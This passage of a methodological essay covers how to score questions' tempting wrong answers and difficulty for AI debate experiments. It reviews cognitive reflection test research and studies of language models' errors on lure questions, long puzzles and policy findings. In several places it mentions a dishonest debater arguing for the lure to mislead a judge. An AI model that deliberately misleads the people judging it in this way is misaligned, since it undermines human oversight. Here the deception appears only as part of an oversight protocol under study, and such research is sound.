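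The contrast between Jev's 1% and people's 55% comes partly from the format. People typed their own answers, while Jev chose from a list that included the correct answer and only had to check it. Jev can't write free answers, so there is no way to test what it would have answered without the list. The 150 questions are also variations on three puzzles, and all of them may have been in its training data. Still, the result shows that Jev would begin a two-answer or four-answer debate on these questions favoring the honest side.

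Other questions did have lures for Jev. Yang and colleagues had it play games in which two players each choose one of three moves simultaneously, and both can see all the payoffs. In one game, the opponent had a move that gave it the highest payoff whatever Jev did, so a sensible opponent would choose it. Against that move, Jev's payoff was 83 for option B and 62 for option C. Averaged over the opponent's three moves, though, Jev's payoff was 77.7 for C and 46.3 for B. Jev gave C a probability of 0.79 and B 0.13. When the researchers added a sentence saying which move the opponent would make, B's probability rose to 0.96.

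The researchers had defined the lure in advance as the option with the highest average payoff. In games where that option was wrong, Jev was right about a third of the time, no better than chance. It chose the lure in 90% of its errors, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were random. When asked separately what the opponent would do, Jev was right 90% of the time, so the errors weren't caused by ignorance of the opponent's choice.

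In a text-based household game, Jev was drawn to an odder wrong answer. It had to put a clean butter knife in a drawer and was holding a dirty one. The instructions mentioned the drawer but not the sink, and Jev went to the drawer. At steps like this one, in games the researchers had set aside to test the idea, Jev chose an acceptable command 36% of the time and a command that merely echoed the task 56% of the time. Yang and colleagues didn't test people on these games, but most people would presumably wash the knife. If so, a survey of laypeople would have found almost no pull toward the wrong answer.

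### Models told to imitate people

*Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on two reflection tests of four questions each. One was an established test that many people had already seen, and the other was newly assembled. On the new test, 473 adults in the UK and the US gave the tempting wrong answer 41.1% of the time and some other wrong answer 22.8% of the time. The tempting answer made up 14% of the replies to one question and 57% of the replies to another.

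In each run, a model received a person's profile, including age, personality and a level of cognitive reflection from 0 to 4, and answered as that person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every question on both tests correctly, even when its profile described someone who rarely reflects. On the new test, Claude Sonnet 5 gave tempting wrong answers 25.5% of the time, and in a smaller run with 150 profiles, Claude Fable 5 gave them 40.3% of the time, close to the human rate.

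Models sometimes matched people's average without behaving like them. Claude Sonnet 5 gave tempting answers on the established test at the same rate as people, 33.3%, after the researchers adjusted the human figure for people who knew the questions. But half of the people it imitated got full marks, and the tempting answers were concentrated among the rest. In the three models that made such errors in the full runs, scores on the two tests correlated at between 0.88 and 0.97, compared with 0.36 in people. The models seem to have treated the profile's reflection level as a general instruction to answer well or badly, while people are tempted by only some questions.

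The effect of switching reasoning off might seem backwards. The table shows how often each model gave tempting wrong answers across both tests, which used the same 150 profiles.

| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.7% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.0% |

A model with room to reason likely worked out what a careless person would say, while the same model answering at once just gave the right answer. It is less likely that these were the models' own mistakes, because then reasoning would have made two of them much more prone to the traps that reflection is supposed to prevent. Weatherhead and colleagues didn't test the cause, but two of their results fit the first explanation. Tempting answers became much rarer as the profile's reflection level rose. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which otherwise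 gave no tempting answers, gave them 10.2% of the time when its instructions said that plausible wrong answers counted as playing the role correctly.

So these figures don't show how the models would answer as judges, or that reasoning makes a judge more likely to choose a tempting wrong answer. Among the debate judges that Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024, asking for reasoning before the verdict either lowered accuracy or made no significant difference. They suspected that weak judges that reasoned for themselves relied less on the debaters' better reasoning. Because the evidence on reasoning is mixed, the only safe course is to measure each judge with and without it and use the baseline that matches the judge's setting in the debate. The baseline prompt should also give the judge a role only if the debate gives it the same one.

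### When a question needs a new score

A survey of laypeople can't replace a model's own baseline. People fell for most of the reflection puzzles and Jev for almost none, while the household game had a lure for Jev that a survey would probably miss. A survey is still a cheap way to find candidate questions, because Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk found that students' and models' mistakes partly overlap. Models can't replace a survey of people either. When models imitated people, they made anywhere from no tempting errors to about as many as people make, so an experimenter with human judges has to survey people.

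A new model needs a new baseline even if it comes from the same developer. GPT-3 gave the intuitive answer in 80% of its replies and ChatGPT-4 gave it in none, so questions chosen because they drew intuitive answers from the older model would have been useless for testing the newer one. A new version of a model released under an old name also needs a new baseline. Experimenters should request a specific version where the provider allows it, and finish the baseline and the debates before the provider withdraws that version. DeepSeek V4-Pro's provider has already withdrawn the version that Weatherhead and colleagues used.

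Changing the judge's reasoning setting, its instructions, the wording of the question or the candidate answers also requires a new score. The judge may not be at all inclined to choose a different wrong answer, and adding one sentence changed Jev's answers to the jacket questions. Changing only the order of the answers doesn't require a new score if the original baseline covered both orders.

For smaller changes, such as a new temperature or a reformatted prompt, the experimenter can first repeat the baseline on a few dozen questions whose old scores span a range. Some answers will differ even when the setup stays the same. When Yang and colleagues sent Jev identical requests twice, its probabilities moved by 0.04 on average and its chosen option changed in 12% of cases. The experimenter therefore needs to run the old setup twice as well, to measure this variation. If the new setup's scores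 differ from the old ones by clearly more than that, every question needs a new baseline.

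## Questions matched for difficulty, with and without a tempting wrong answer

A pull score is worth collecting only if a lure (a tempting wrong answer) affects more than how many people get the question wrong. Psychologists have argued for years over a closely related issue, whether questions with lures test anything that ordinary mathematics questions of the same difficulty don't.

### The cognitive reflection test

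The argument is about the cognitive reflection test, which Frederick published in 2005. Its three questions are the bat-and-ball problem and the original widget and lily-pad puzzles. In the lily-pad puzzle, a patch of lily pads that doubles in size daily covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is how long it takes to cover half. Many people answer 24 days, but the correct answer is 47.

Frederick suggested that the test measures whether people stop to check the first answer that comes to mind. He thought the mathematics hardly mattered, because anyone who noticed that 10 cents was wrong could easily find the right price. In effect, he claimed that the questions have a strong pull and very little hardness.

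The test became popular because it usually takes under two minutes and predicts a surprising range of traits and outcomes. Meyer and colleagues list patience, job performance, weaker religious belief and less willingness to find meaning in profound-sounding nonsense. But a high score requires both mathematics and checking, so either skill could explain any of these links.

### Twenty-four questions and one ability

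Attali and Bar-Hillel suspected that the test was simply a good mathematics test. To find out, they looked for lures in 365 ordinary mathematics questions from a graduate admissions test, which students had already answered while being timed.

Attali and Bar-Hillel started with the 207 easier questions and picked out those on which wrong answers typically came at least 10 seconds faster than right ones. There were 14, and on 12 of them a single wrong answer accounted for the difference. They call such an answer a fast lure. For example, in a question about the side length of a square whose perimeter is 25, the fast lure is 5 and the correct answer is 6.25.

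Their first experiment used 24 questions. Six were ordinary mathematics questions with a tempting wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. Twelve came from the same question bank, but their wrong answers took at least 10 seconds longer than the right ones. The other six were reflection questions like Frederick's. The 252 participants, all paid online workers, got 58% of the first kind right, 52% of the second and 62% of the third.

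The 10-second rule finds lures without anyone judging what looks tempting, but it would miss a wrong answer that people reach slowly, by carefully following a faulty method. Its findings also don't always carry over to a new group. On a question about a right triangle, only 4% of the online workers gave the lure identified from the students' fast answers, while 12% gave a different wrong number.

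If resisting lures were a separate ability, some people who are good at ordinary mathematics would do badly on lure questions in general, and some who are weak at it would do well on them. Results on the lure questions would correlate more strongly with each other than with results on the other questions. *Factor analysis* tests for this by comparing how well a model with one ability and models with several fit the answers.

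A model with one underlying ability fitted the answers to the 24 questions very well, and adding a second ability barely improved the fit. When Attali and Bar-Hillel modeled a separate ability for the reflection questions, they estimated that it had a correlation of 0.90 with mathematical ability. When they grouped all the lure questions under one ability, its correlation with the ability behind the remaining questions was at least 0.94.

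These are *latent* correlations, meaning estimates of how closely two abilities would agree if the tests contained no random error. A simple way to estimate one is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, which describe how consistently each test ranks people. Attali and Bar-Hillel's second experiment gave 1,286 students six reflection questions and 20 mathematics questions without lures. The scores correlated at 0.66 and the reliabilities were 0.64 and 0.81, so the latent correlation was

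0.66 / √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.92

Lures also did not clearly make questions better at predicting how participants did on other tasks, which covered reasoning errors, such as the gambler's fallacy, and choices about money. Among the 252 online workers, the five reflection questions whose lures worked correlated with those tasks at 0.52, the same as the five best mathematics questions without lures. Among the 567 students who did the tasks in the second experiment, the figures were 0.54 and 0.48, a gap that could be due to chance. Attali and Bar-Hillel concluded that reflection questions are excellent mathematics questions, and that the lures don't explain why these questions predict results on other tasks.

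Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015) had already found something similar in *Why does the Cognitive Reflection Test (sometimes) predict utilitarian moral judgment*. They changed the numbers in reflection questions to remove the obvious wrong answer, so that people had to work the problem out. The new versions could predict moral judgments as well as the originals. According to Attali and Bar-Hillel's summary, answers also tended to cluster by subject matter, whether or not the questions had an obvious wrong answer.

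Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić (2020), in *A reflection on cognitive reflection*, gave 506 students in Zagreb ten reflection questions and four numeracy questions that had no lures. The latent correlation between the two sets was 0.93, and a model with one ability again fitted about as well as a model with two.

The same students judged four arguments that had lures but no arithmetic. One was "All flowers have petals; roses have petals; therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, but people are tempted to accept the argument because the conclusion is true. If resisting lures were a distinct ability, scores on these arguments should have correlated more strongly with scores on the reflection questions than with scores on the numeracy test. The latent correlations were 0.66 with the reflection questions and 0.68 with the numeracy test.

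Erceg and colleagues think the shared ability involves more than mathematical skill. They suggest that some people are careful from the start, which helps with any question where taking more time makes a mistake less likely. The same habit would keep someone from forgetting to carry a digit in a multiplication and from answering "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem.

### The two sides run an experiment together

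Attali and Bar-Hillel then joined Frederick, Meyer and Kahneman in an *adversarial collaboration*, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Their 4,407 participants answered the eight lure puzzles already described, such as the drill and hammer, and eight questions from the Graduate Record Exam, an American test for admission to graduate study. The two sets were about equally hard, but the exam questions had no dominant lure.

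Scores on the two sets correlated at 0.75, and the latent correlation was 0.88. This time the team concluded that there were two abilities. Adding a second ability to the model reduced a standard measure of its misfit to the answers by 22%.

The two sets also predicted different things. The table shows roughly how much of the variation between people each set could explain by itself, calculated from the correlation of 0.75 and the regression results that Meyer and colleagues report.

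| Predicted measure | Eight lure questions | Eight exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic skill | 36% | 46% |
| Beliefs about evolution, religion, the paranormal and profound-sounding nonsense | 17% | 15% |
| Choices about delay and risk | 9% | 7% |
| Eight questions with lures but little or no mathematics | 30% | 22% |

The lure questions predicted arithmetic less well and everything else better. The differences for beliefs and choices are only about two percentage points, but with so many participants they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

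A second test can seem to add information just because the first one is unreliable. Meyer and colleagues therefore estimated what an infinitely long version of the exam test would predict. The lure questions still improved predictions of beliefs, choices and answers to the non-mathematical questions. This held for 30 of the 34 items in those three measures.

The new result conflicts less with the earlier data than the conclusions suggest. Its latent correlation of 0.88 is barely lower than the earlier 0.90 and 0.92. Attali and Bar-Hillel also found that a model with two abilities fit significantly better than one with a single ability in most of their comparisons, but they dismissed the improvement as too small to matter. They suggested that reflection questions might stand out more in predicting outcomes that involve no problem-solving, such as religious belief.

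Squaring 0.88 gives 0.77, so people's abilities on the two sets share about three-quarters of their variation. The dispute is about the remaining quarter, which was too small to help much in predicting performance on reasoning tasks but large enough to have a detectable relationship with beliefs and preferences.

The evidence on non-mathematical lures is mixed. Meyer and colleagues found a latent correlation of 0.88 between their mathematical and non-mathematical lure questions, compared with the 0.66 that Erceg and colleagues found for their four arguments. The joint study had far more participants and a more varied set of questions, so it is the better evidence that resisting lures is partly a separate ability.

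### Telling people which answers were wrong

Near the end of the joint experiment, Meyer and colleagues showed participants the questions they had missed, told them their answers were wrong and let them try again. On the eight lure questions, the average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9, so participants corrected on average 1.2 of the 5.3 questions they had missed, or about 23%.

If the questions had been tempting but otherwise easy, most people would probably have solved them once they knew their answer was wrong. The most common errors made up about 3.7 of the 5.3 misses. Even if every corrected answer had started as one of these errors, people would have corrected only about a third of them. So for this group the questions were hard as well as tempting. Frederick's original view that noticing the error nearly solves the problem looks too optimistic.

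Scores that included the corrections behaved more like mathematics scores. They were better than the original scores at predicting arithmetic skill and performance on exam questions, but worse at predicting choices about money and answers to the non-mathematical questions. We would expect this if telling people about their errors removed much of the influence of the tempting wrong answers, so that the scores depended more on mathematical skill.

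The same procedure could give each debate question its own hardness score. In an invented example, 100 people answer questions C and D. On each question, 30 are right, 60 give the lure and 10 give other wrong answers. The experimenter then tells everyone who was wrong to try again. Of the 60 people who gave the lure, 48 find the right answer on question C, but only 12 do on question D. The questions have the same difficulty and the same lure share, but among people who fell for the lure, 20% still fail on C and 80% on D. Once an honest debater discredits the lure, most of these people can find the right answer to C on their own, but most still need help with D.

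The 20% and 80% figures are only rough measures of hardness. People who fall for a lure are probably weaker at mathematics than those who don't, so their failure rate may be higher than that of judges in general. Some people who fail the second time may be tired of the survey, and others may lack a fact they need. A second attempt also lets people fix slips unrelated to a lure. The experimenter can estimate how often that happens by also offering a second attempt on questions without lures.

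The answers also have to be free responses. If a question has only two options, telling people they chose the wrong one gives them the answer.

Another design would draw on all respondents, not only those who had already failed. Before they answer, the experimenter could tell a random half of them that the hammer does not cost $20. The share of that half who still get the price wrong would estimate hardness for the whole group. The warning might make people more careful than usual, so the experimenter should also rule out one wrong answer on each question that has no lure.

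In a debate, the honest debater tells the judge that the lure is wrong, the dishonest debater denies it, and no trusted authority settles the matter. A second-chance score therefore estimates how hard the question would still be if the honest debater had already convinced the judge on this point.

### A model with two steps

It is also possible to estimate pull and hardness from a single round of answers. Böckenholt (2012), in *The Cognitive-Miser Response Model*, treats an answer as the result of two steps. A person first resists the lure, with probability *r*, or gives it as their answer. Someone who resists it then works out the correct answer with probability *s*. So

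P(lure) = 1 − *r*

P(correct) = *r* × *s*

P(another wrong answer) = *r* × (1 − *s*)

Both probabilities depend on the person and the question. Each person has one ability for resisting lures and another for calculating, and each question has one value for how easy its lure is to resist and another for how easy the remaining work is.

Böckenholt tested the model by comparing people's answers at different times of day. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* (Sinayev and Peters, 2015) reports that morning people resisted lures better in the morning and evening people did so in the evening. Their ability to calculate did not change. If a single ability controlled both steps, the time of day should have affected both.

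Sinayev and Peters fitted the model to about 1,400 American adults' answers to five questions. The last two columns of the table show their estimates converted into probabilities for a person of average ability.

| Question | Gave the lure | Correct | Chance of resisting the lure | Chance of then finding the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 78% | 14% | 16% | 58% |
| Student ranked 15th from both ends | 67% | 18% | 29% | 43% |
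| Lily pads | 54% | 29% | 44% | 56% |
| Buying and selling a pig | 43% | 31% | 59% | 51% |
| Shares that fall 50%, then rise 75% | 43% | 47% | 59% | 89% |

The lily-pad and pig questions are almost equally difficult (29% and 31% correct), but the lily-pad question has the stronger lure. Across the first four questions, the chance of resisting the lure ranges from 16% to 59%, while the chance of then finding the correct answer ranges only from 43% to 58%. The shares question was multiple choice with three options, so anyone who rejected the lure had at least an even chance of guessing correctly.

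Simple division gives similar figures. On the bat-and-ball problem, 22% avoided the lure and 14% were correct, so about 64% of those who avoided it found the answer. The model's figure is lower, at 58%, because it adjusts for the fact that people who resist lures also tend to be better at calculating (the correlation between the two abilities was 0.40).

The model assumes that people who give the lure never get as far as calculating. But someone might check 10 cents, see that it is wrong, fail to find anything better and write it down anyway. The model would count that as pull, although the person failed because the question was hard. Stupple and colleagues (2017) questioned, based on response times, whether people who give the lure are just avoiding effort. Careless respondents make the model underestimate pull, because it counts a nonsense answer as an escape from the lure.

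Checking an answer also requires some arithmetic. In Sinayev and Peters' data, people who were better at resisting lures also tended to score higher on a separate numeracy test, with a correlation of 0.46. Checking and calculation are therefore easier to separate in theory than in people's actual reasoning.

The estimates of *s* may also be too high for the people a debater most needs to persuade. Under the model, an average person who resists the lure has a better than even chance of finding the answer on four of the five questions. Yet participants in the joint experiment corrected fewer than a quarter of their wrong answers. Some of this gap may come from differences in the questions and participants, but the model also estimates *s* from people who resisted the lure without help, while the second-chance test measures what people can do after they have answered wrongly. The second-chance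 test is closer to the situation of a judge who starts a debate believing the lure.

Sinayev and Peters also found that the ability to calculate predicted whether people gave consistent estimates of risk, and that the ability to resist lures added nothing to the prediction. Pennycook and Ross (2016) replied in a commentary also titled *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, which reanalyzed an earlier study. In that study, resisting lures predicted religious belief, traditional moral values and moral judgments about disgusting acts, while calculation and numeracy did not. As in the joint experiment, the separate contribution of resisting lures was clearest for beliefs that involve no calculation.

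### Changing the numbers

Writing a control version of a question is a more direct way to find out what a lure adds. In one kind of control, like those given to Jev, the tempting answer is correct. Travers, Rolison and Feeney (2016) used such controls in *The time course of conflict on the Cognitive Reflection Test*, while recording how people moved a mouse cursor towards their chosen answer.

On the ordinary questions, people who chose the correct answer tended to move towards the lure first, but people who chose the lure did not first move towards the correct answer. This supports the order of the steps in Böckenholt's model. It also fits the evidence from erasure marks on students' answer sheets that counts of wrong answers miss people who were tempted but answered correctly.

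Some people may not consider the lure first, though. On two of Attali and Bar-Hillel's six reflection questions, correct answers came faster than lure answers. That is hard to explain if everyone who answered correctly had to reject the lure first, unless many already knew the puzzles.

To measure how hard a question is, the experimenter needs a control question with no tempting answer. If the control has a tempting answer that is correct, people can answer correctly without doing the work that the original question requires.

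In an example from Frederick, a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel, so the bagel costs 12 cents. The equation has the same form as the one in the bat-and-ball problem, but an answer doesn't come to mind as readily. Frederick noted that some people who did badly on his test could solve problems like this one, but in a later study that Sinayev and Peters cite, 58% of people got them wrong.

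Attali and Bar-Hillel seem to have produced another such control by accident. In their version, soup and salad cost $5.50 together, and the soup costs a dollar more than the salad. They expected people to answer $2.50 for the salad, but only 3% did. Another 7% answered $4.50, which comes from the same subtraction that produces 10 cents in the original problem, and 67% gave the correct answer, $2.25. Small changes to the numbers can evidently remove most of the temptation to answer wrongly.

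The error rates on these two controls were 58% and 33%, but they came from different groups, and many of the online workers may have seen similar puzzles. To measure pull and hardness for a question, the experimenter has to give the original and the control to random halves of the same group. If the control has no lure and is otherwise just as hard, the share who get it right estimates *s*. Dividing the share who get the original right by that figure gives an estimate of *r*.

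If 60% of people solve the control and 24% solve the original, *r* is 0.24/0.60 = 0.40, so about 60% should give the lure. If 60% do, the two estimates agree. If only 45% do, the new numbers may have made the control easier in some other way. The experimenter should also check that wrong answers to the control don't cluster on one value, since someone who subtracts 13 from 37 will answer 24 cents.

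Controls don't have to involve arithmetic. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* (2016) describes versions without a conflict for classic probability questions and for the reflection test. But conceptual questions like the one about the melting ice cube have no numbers to change, and rewriting one to remove the tempting answer may also change the reasoning it requires. For those questions, the second-chance test is probably easier to use.

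### Abilities of people and properties of questions

Most of this dispute is about differences between people. The latent correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 mean that people who do well on questions with lures also tend to do well on questions without them, not that a question's pull and its hardness are nearly the same property.

A single ability could explain who succeeds on mathematics questions both with and without a tempting wrong answer, even though judges would need different help with each kind. Similarly, strength might explain all the differences in how well people lift suitcases and open jars. The weight of a suitcase and the tightness of a lid would still be different properties, and adding wheels would help only with the suitcase.

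If the most tempting questions in a debate experiment were also the hardest, nobody could tell which property was affecting the judges, even with good evidence that people have two separate abilities. The set needs some questions that are tempting but easy to work out, some that are hard but not tempting, some that are both, and some that are neither. Sinayev and Peters' estimates are useful because they give each question two values, but they cover only five questions. The joint experiment had 4,407 people but only eight questions of each kind. Adding more people would make the scores for those questions more precise, but would reveal little about how temptation and difficulty vary across other questions.

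Matching questions on difficulty also causes a problem, because the questions without a lure are then harder to work out. Suppose 40% of people resist the lure on a question and 75% of those find the answer, so 30% answer correctly. A question without a lure that 30% answer correctly is equally difficult, but its *s* is only 0.30, compared with 0.75 for the first question. For the same reason, the exam questions in the joint experiment presumably required more mathematics than the lure questions, which may partly explain why the exam questions predicted arithmetic skill better.

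Comparing questions matched in this way can show whether debate helps misled judges more than judges who can't do the working. It can't isolate the effect of the lure, because the hardness has changed too. A control version with the same *s* of 0.75 and no lure would isolate that effect, but 75% of people would get it right without debate, leaving judges much less room to improve.

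## Length, missing knowledge, answer format and memorised answers

A control version isolates the effect of a lure only if nothing else about the question changes. The rewritten question may also be longer, depend on a different fact, offer different options or look less like a puzzle that respondents remember. Any of these changes can affect how often respondents answer wrongly, and some can make them agree on the same wrong answer. The experimenter can test for each effect by changing one feature at a time.

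### Padding a question and cutting it down

To test the effect of length, the experimenter randomly gives half the respondents a long version of a question and the other half a short version, with every necessary fact in both. In an invented example, 30% of people answer a 400-word version correctly, 50% give the lure and 20% give other wrong answers. If 40% answer an 80-word version correctly, 50% give the lure and 10% give other wrong answers, the extra words caused scattered mistakes but did not make the lure more attractive. If instead 70% answer the short version correctly and only 15% give the lure, most people who gave the lure on the long version had probably missed a condition in the text.

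Padding a short question can also lower accuracy. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) used 100 scenarios, such as whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models answer "walk" because the distance is short, although the car has to be there. Adding one neutral sentence lowered accuracy for all 14 models tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The drop was 2 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 16 for Llama-4. But in a second experiment on six models, three other kinds of filler changed accuracy by no more than 4 points. One sentence adds little length, so the first result may have more to do with what the added sentences were about. An experimenter should try several fillers, and also pad a control version without a lure, to see whether padding causes errors in general or makes the lure more tempting.

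Longer questions are often harder in other ways as well. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025), in *CogniLoad*, avoided this problem by generating logic puzzles with a computer program. A puzzle describes several people, including details such as the colour of their socks and the music they last heard. A series of statements then changes these details. For example, everyone in green socks might switch to electronic music. The final question asks for one detail about one person. The program has three independent settings:

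- *Intrinsic difficulty*, from 1 to 10, controls the number of people and details, and how many conditions a statement can contain.
- *Length* is the number of statements, from 20 to 250.
- *Relevance* is the share of statements that change the person in the final question, from 5% to 95%. The rest are distractors.

Kaiser and colleagues tested 22 models on all 140 combinations of their chosen settings. Puzzle length had the largest effect. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model from DeepSeek solved 89% of puzzles with 20 statements and 48% of those with 100. GPT-5, the strongest model, solved 98% with 50 statements and 76% with 250. Distractors had a smaller effect and, oddly, most models did worst when between a quarter and a half of the statements were relevant.

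The researchers fitted one regression to each model's results, with all three causes in it:

log-odds of a correct answer = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × difficulty + *β*₂ × log₁₀(length) + *β*₃ × relevance + *β*₄ × relevance²

The log-odds are the logarithm of P/(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. For the Llama model, *β*₁ was −0.30 and *β*₂ was −3.28. Doubling the length lowers the log-odds by 3.28 × 0.301, or 0.99, about as much as raising the difficulty setting by 3.3.

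But raising the length setting adds relevant statements as well as padding. If half the statements are relevant, going from 20 statements to 250 raises the number of relevant ones from 10 to 125, so the puzzle takes more steps to solve. A fairer comparison keeps the number of relevant statements fixed. For example, a 20-statement puzzle at 25% relevance and a 100-statement puzzle at 5% both have five. At a difficulty of 3, the fitted equation predicts that the Llama model will solve 93% of the first kind and 68% of the second. Even this gap overstates the effect of extra words, because the distractors look like relevant statements and the solver has to check each one.

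These puzzles weren't designed to make a particular wrong answer attractive, so length can evidently lower accuracy a great deal without a tempting wrong answer. Some failures occurred because the model ran out of tokens. On the longest puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash used up its 32,000-token allowance in 280 of 350 attempts. Experimenters testing AI judges should count such cases separately from wrong answers.

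### Supplying the missing fact

To test for missing knowledge, the experimenter asks the question, quizzes the respondent on the fact it depends on, supplies that fact and asks the question again. Respondents who only lacked the fact should now answer correctly, while those drawn to the lure should keep choosing it. A randomly chosen half of the respondents should receive an irrelevant fact of the same length instead, because a second attempt may improve answers by itself.

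The car-wash experiment suggests that the second prediction is too simple. Li and colleagues compared four versions of each scenario. The table shows their results, averaged over the 14 models.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The need for the car is left unstated | 83% |
| An added sentence states the need | 93% |
| An added sentence states something neutral | 76% |
| The need is removed, so the tempting answer is right | 73% |

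Stating the need helped every model, although Gemini 3 Pro barely improved. Li and colleagues found signs that the models already knew facts such as that a car wash requires a car, which suggests that missing knowledge did not cause their errors. The researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on each of two open models to detect whether a scenario contained the unstated need. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. Each model answered about 76% of the original scenarios correctly, and about 94% once a sentence stated the need.

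The researchers conclude that the models had the fact but failed to use it. The probe doesn't prove this, because the versions with and without the need also differ in wording, and a classifier could be detecting that difference. A direct quiz ("Does a car have to be at the car wash to get washed?") is easier to interpret and can also be given to people. Combining the quiz with the second attempt gives four outcomes.

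| | Correct once told the fact | Still gives the lure |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the quiz | Probably missing knowledge | A pull, perhaps with missing knowledge |
| Passed the quiz | Knew the fact but hadn't used it | A pull, or trouble applying the fact |

Without the quiz, both kinds of people in the left-hand column seem to have lacked the fact. Those who passed the quiz knew the fact but may well have been drawn to the lure until they were reminded of it. So supplying the fact can remove the lure's pull even for people who already knew it, and only the quiz shows that they did.

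The quiz has to come after the first answer because it can act as a hint. When Li and colleagues told models to list a plan's requirements before answering, accuracy rose by about 4 points on the original scenarios but fell by about 38 on versions with the requirement removed, because the models inferred requirements that weren't there. Llama-4 showed this tendency even without the instruction, getting 79% of the originals right but only 51% of the altered versions. With a model judge, the experimenter can put the quiz in a separate conversation.

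The supplied fact should also not change the question. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes an earlier set of such scenarios, which included an "explicit" car-wash version that asked how to get the car there. The set's creators now warn that this changes the question as well as the hint. The test can't be used when the missing fact is the answer, as with the behaviour of the slinky in OpenAI's experiments.

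### Forty policy questions in two formats

Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, tested four models on 40 published findings about the effects of policies and other events. In one, daycare centres in Israel began to fine parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased. He labelled each finding obvious, ambiguous or counterintuitive, based on what an informed layperson would expect. Each model answered every question ten times with each of five prompts, which produced 8,000 answers.

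The labels are mostly one person's judgment. Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine also predicted the outcomes, and each got between 63% and 65% right. Their agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They didn't assign labels, so we can't tell from this whether they would have called the same findings counterintuitive. But it does suggest that many of the questions had no common expectation for the result to contradict.

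The benchmark also mixes yes-or-no questions with "directional" questions, which ask whether something would increase, decrease or not change significantly. The two formats are spread very unevenly across the labels.

| | Yes/no | Directional |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 0 | 13 |
| Ambiguous | 1 | 5 |
| Counterintuitive | 13 | 8 |
| Accuracy on all questions in this format | 98.7% | 69.3% |

If the models did as well on the 13 counterintuitive yes/no questions as on yes/no questions generally, their accuracy on all 21 counterintuitive findings was about 87%. The counterintuitive findings would then look much easier than the obvious ones, on which accuracy was 68.2%. On directional questions alone, accuracy was about the same for both, at 68.2% for obvious findings and 69% for counterintuitive ones.

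The correct answer to all 14 yes/no questions is "no". A model that answered "no" to everything would have got them all right, so the near-perfect accuracy may not reflect knowledge. The experimenter can test for this by also asking each question in reverse, so that the correct answer is "yes", in a separate conversation.

| | Did the fine increase lateness? | Did the fine reduce lateness? |
|---|---|---|
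| Knows the finding | Yes | No |
| Drawn to the lure | No | Yes |
| Habit of saying no | No | No |

When asked an open question, someone drawn to the lure should also say that lateness fell. If the same wrong belief appears in all three formats, the format did not cause it.

The directional questions pose a different problem because they ask what would have happened *without* the policy. Since the fines increased lateness, the correct answer is "decrease". A model will wrongly answer "increase" if it recalls the finding but overlooks the "without", or if it reads the question correctly but predicts that fines reduce lateness.

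This makes the errors hard to interpret. When the correct answer was "increase", 72% of wrong answers were "decrease", compared with the 50% expected if both wrong options were equally attractive. He takes this as a sign that the models relied on an intuitive but mistaken theory. But the figure includes obvious findings, such as the effect of California's tobacco control programme. Ordinary intuition that the programme reduced smoking should lead to the right answer, so a model that gave the opposite answer more likely misread the question.

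### What reasoning did on the policy questions

The main result in He's paper is that step-by-step reasoning helped less on counterintuitive findings. On directional questions, it raised accuracy by 26.7 points for obvious findings and 13.8 for counterintuitive ones. In the regression covering both formats, reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 17.3 on obvious findings and by 4.8 on counterintuitive ones (17.3 × the interaction of 0.278). He suggests that the reasoning starts from the intuitive answer and only partly overcomes it.

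Misreading could produce the same pattern. Suppose that models answering at once overlook the "without" 25% of the time, and that reasoning cures this completely. Suppose also that they never hold a false belief about an obvious policy, but hold one about a counterintuitive policy 15% of the time, with or without reasoning. On obvious findings, accuracy rises from 75% to 100%. On counterintuitive ones, a model that both holds the false belief and misreads the question gives the correct answer by accident, so accuracy before reasoning is

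0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.675

and it rises to 85%. The gains are 25 points and 17.5 points, although reasoning never began from an intuition. In this example a lure still explains why accuracy stops at 85%, but not because it corrupted the reasoning. Asking directly what the policy did would help to tell the two explanations apart.

With reasoning, the models got 83.8% of the counterintuitive directional questions right, against about 97% of the other directional questions. This gap is the best evidence in the data that the label matters, but there are only eight counterintuitive directional findings, and two were much harder than the rest. Across all prompts, accuracy was 39% on the question about daycare fines and 38% on the one about laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns. Accuracy on the other six averaged about 79%, which is higher than on the obvious findings. Both hard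 questions may well have strong lures, but the label as a whole predicts much less.

Taking a majority vote over ten repetitions raised accuracy on the counterintuitive directional questions only from 69% to 71.9%, so the models made the same mistakes repeatedly. Either a consistent pull toward the intuitive answer or a consistent misreading of the question could explain this.

Accuracy was also unrelated to how often the underlying study had been cited (*p* = 0.84). He infers that the models have learned the findings but fail to reason with them. Citation counts are a weak measure of a model's knowledge, though, particularly when every study was chosen for being prominent. Asking each model what the daycare study found would be more informative.

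He also calls intuitiveness the dominant factor, because differences between cases accounted for 67% of the variation that the regression left over. That figure comes from a term that gives every case its own level of difficulty. Its variance was 6.706, and the standard formula for this kind of regression compares it with a fixed amount of random variation:

6.706 / (6.706 + *π*²/3) = 0.671

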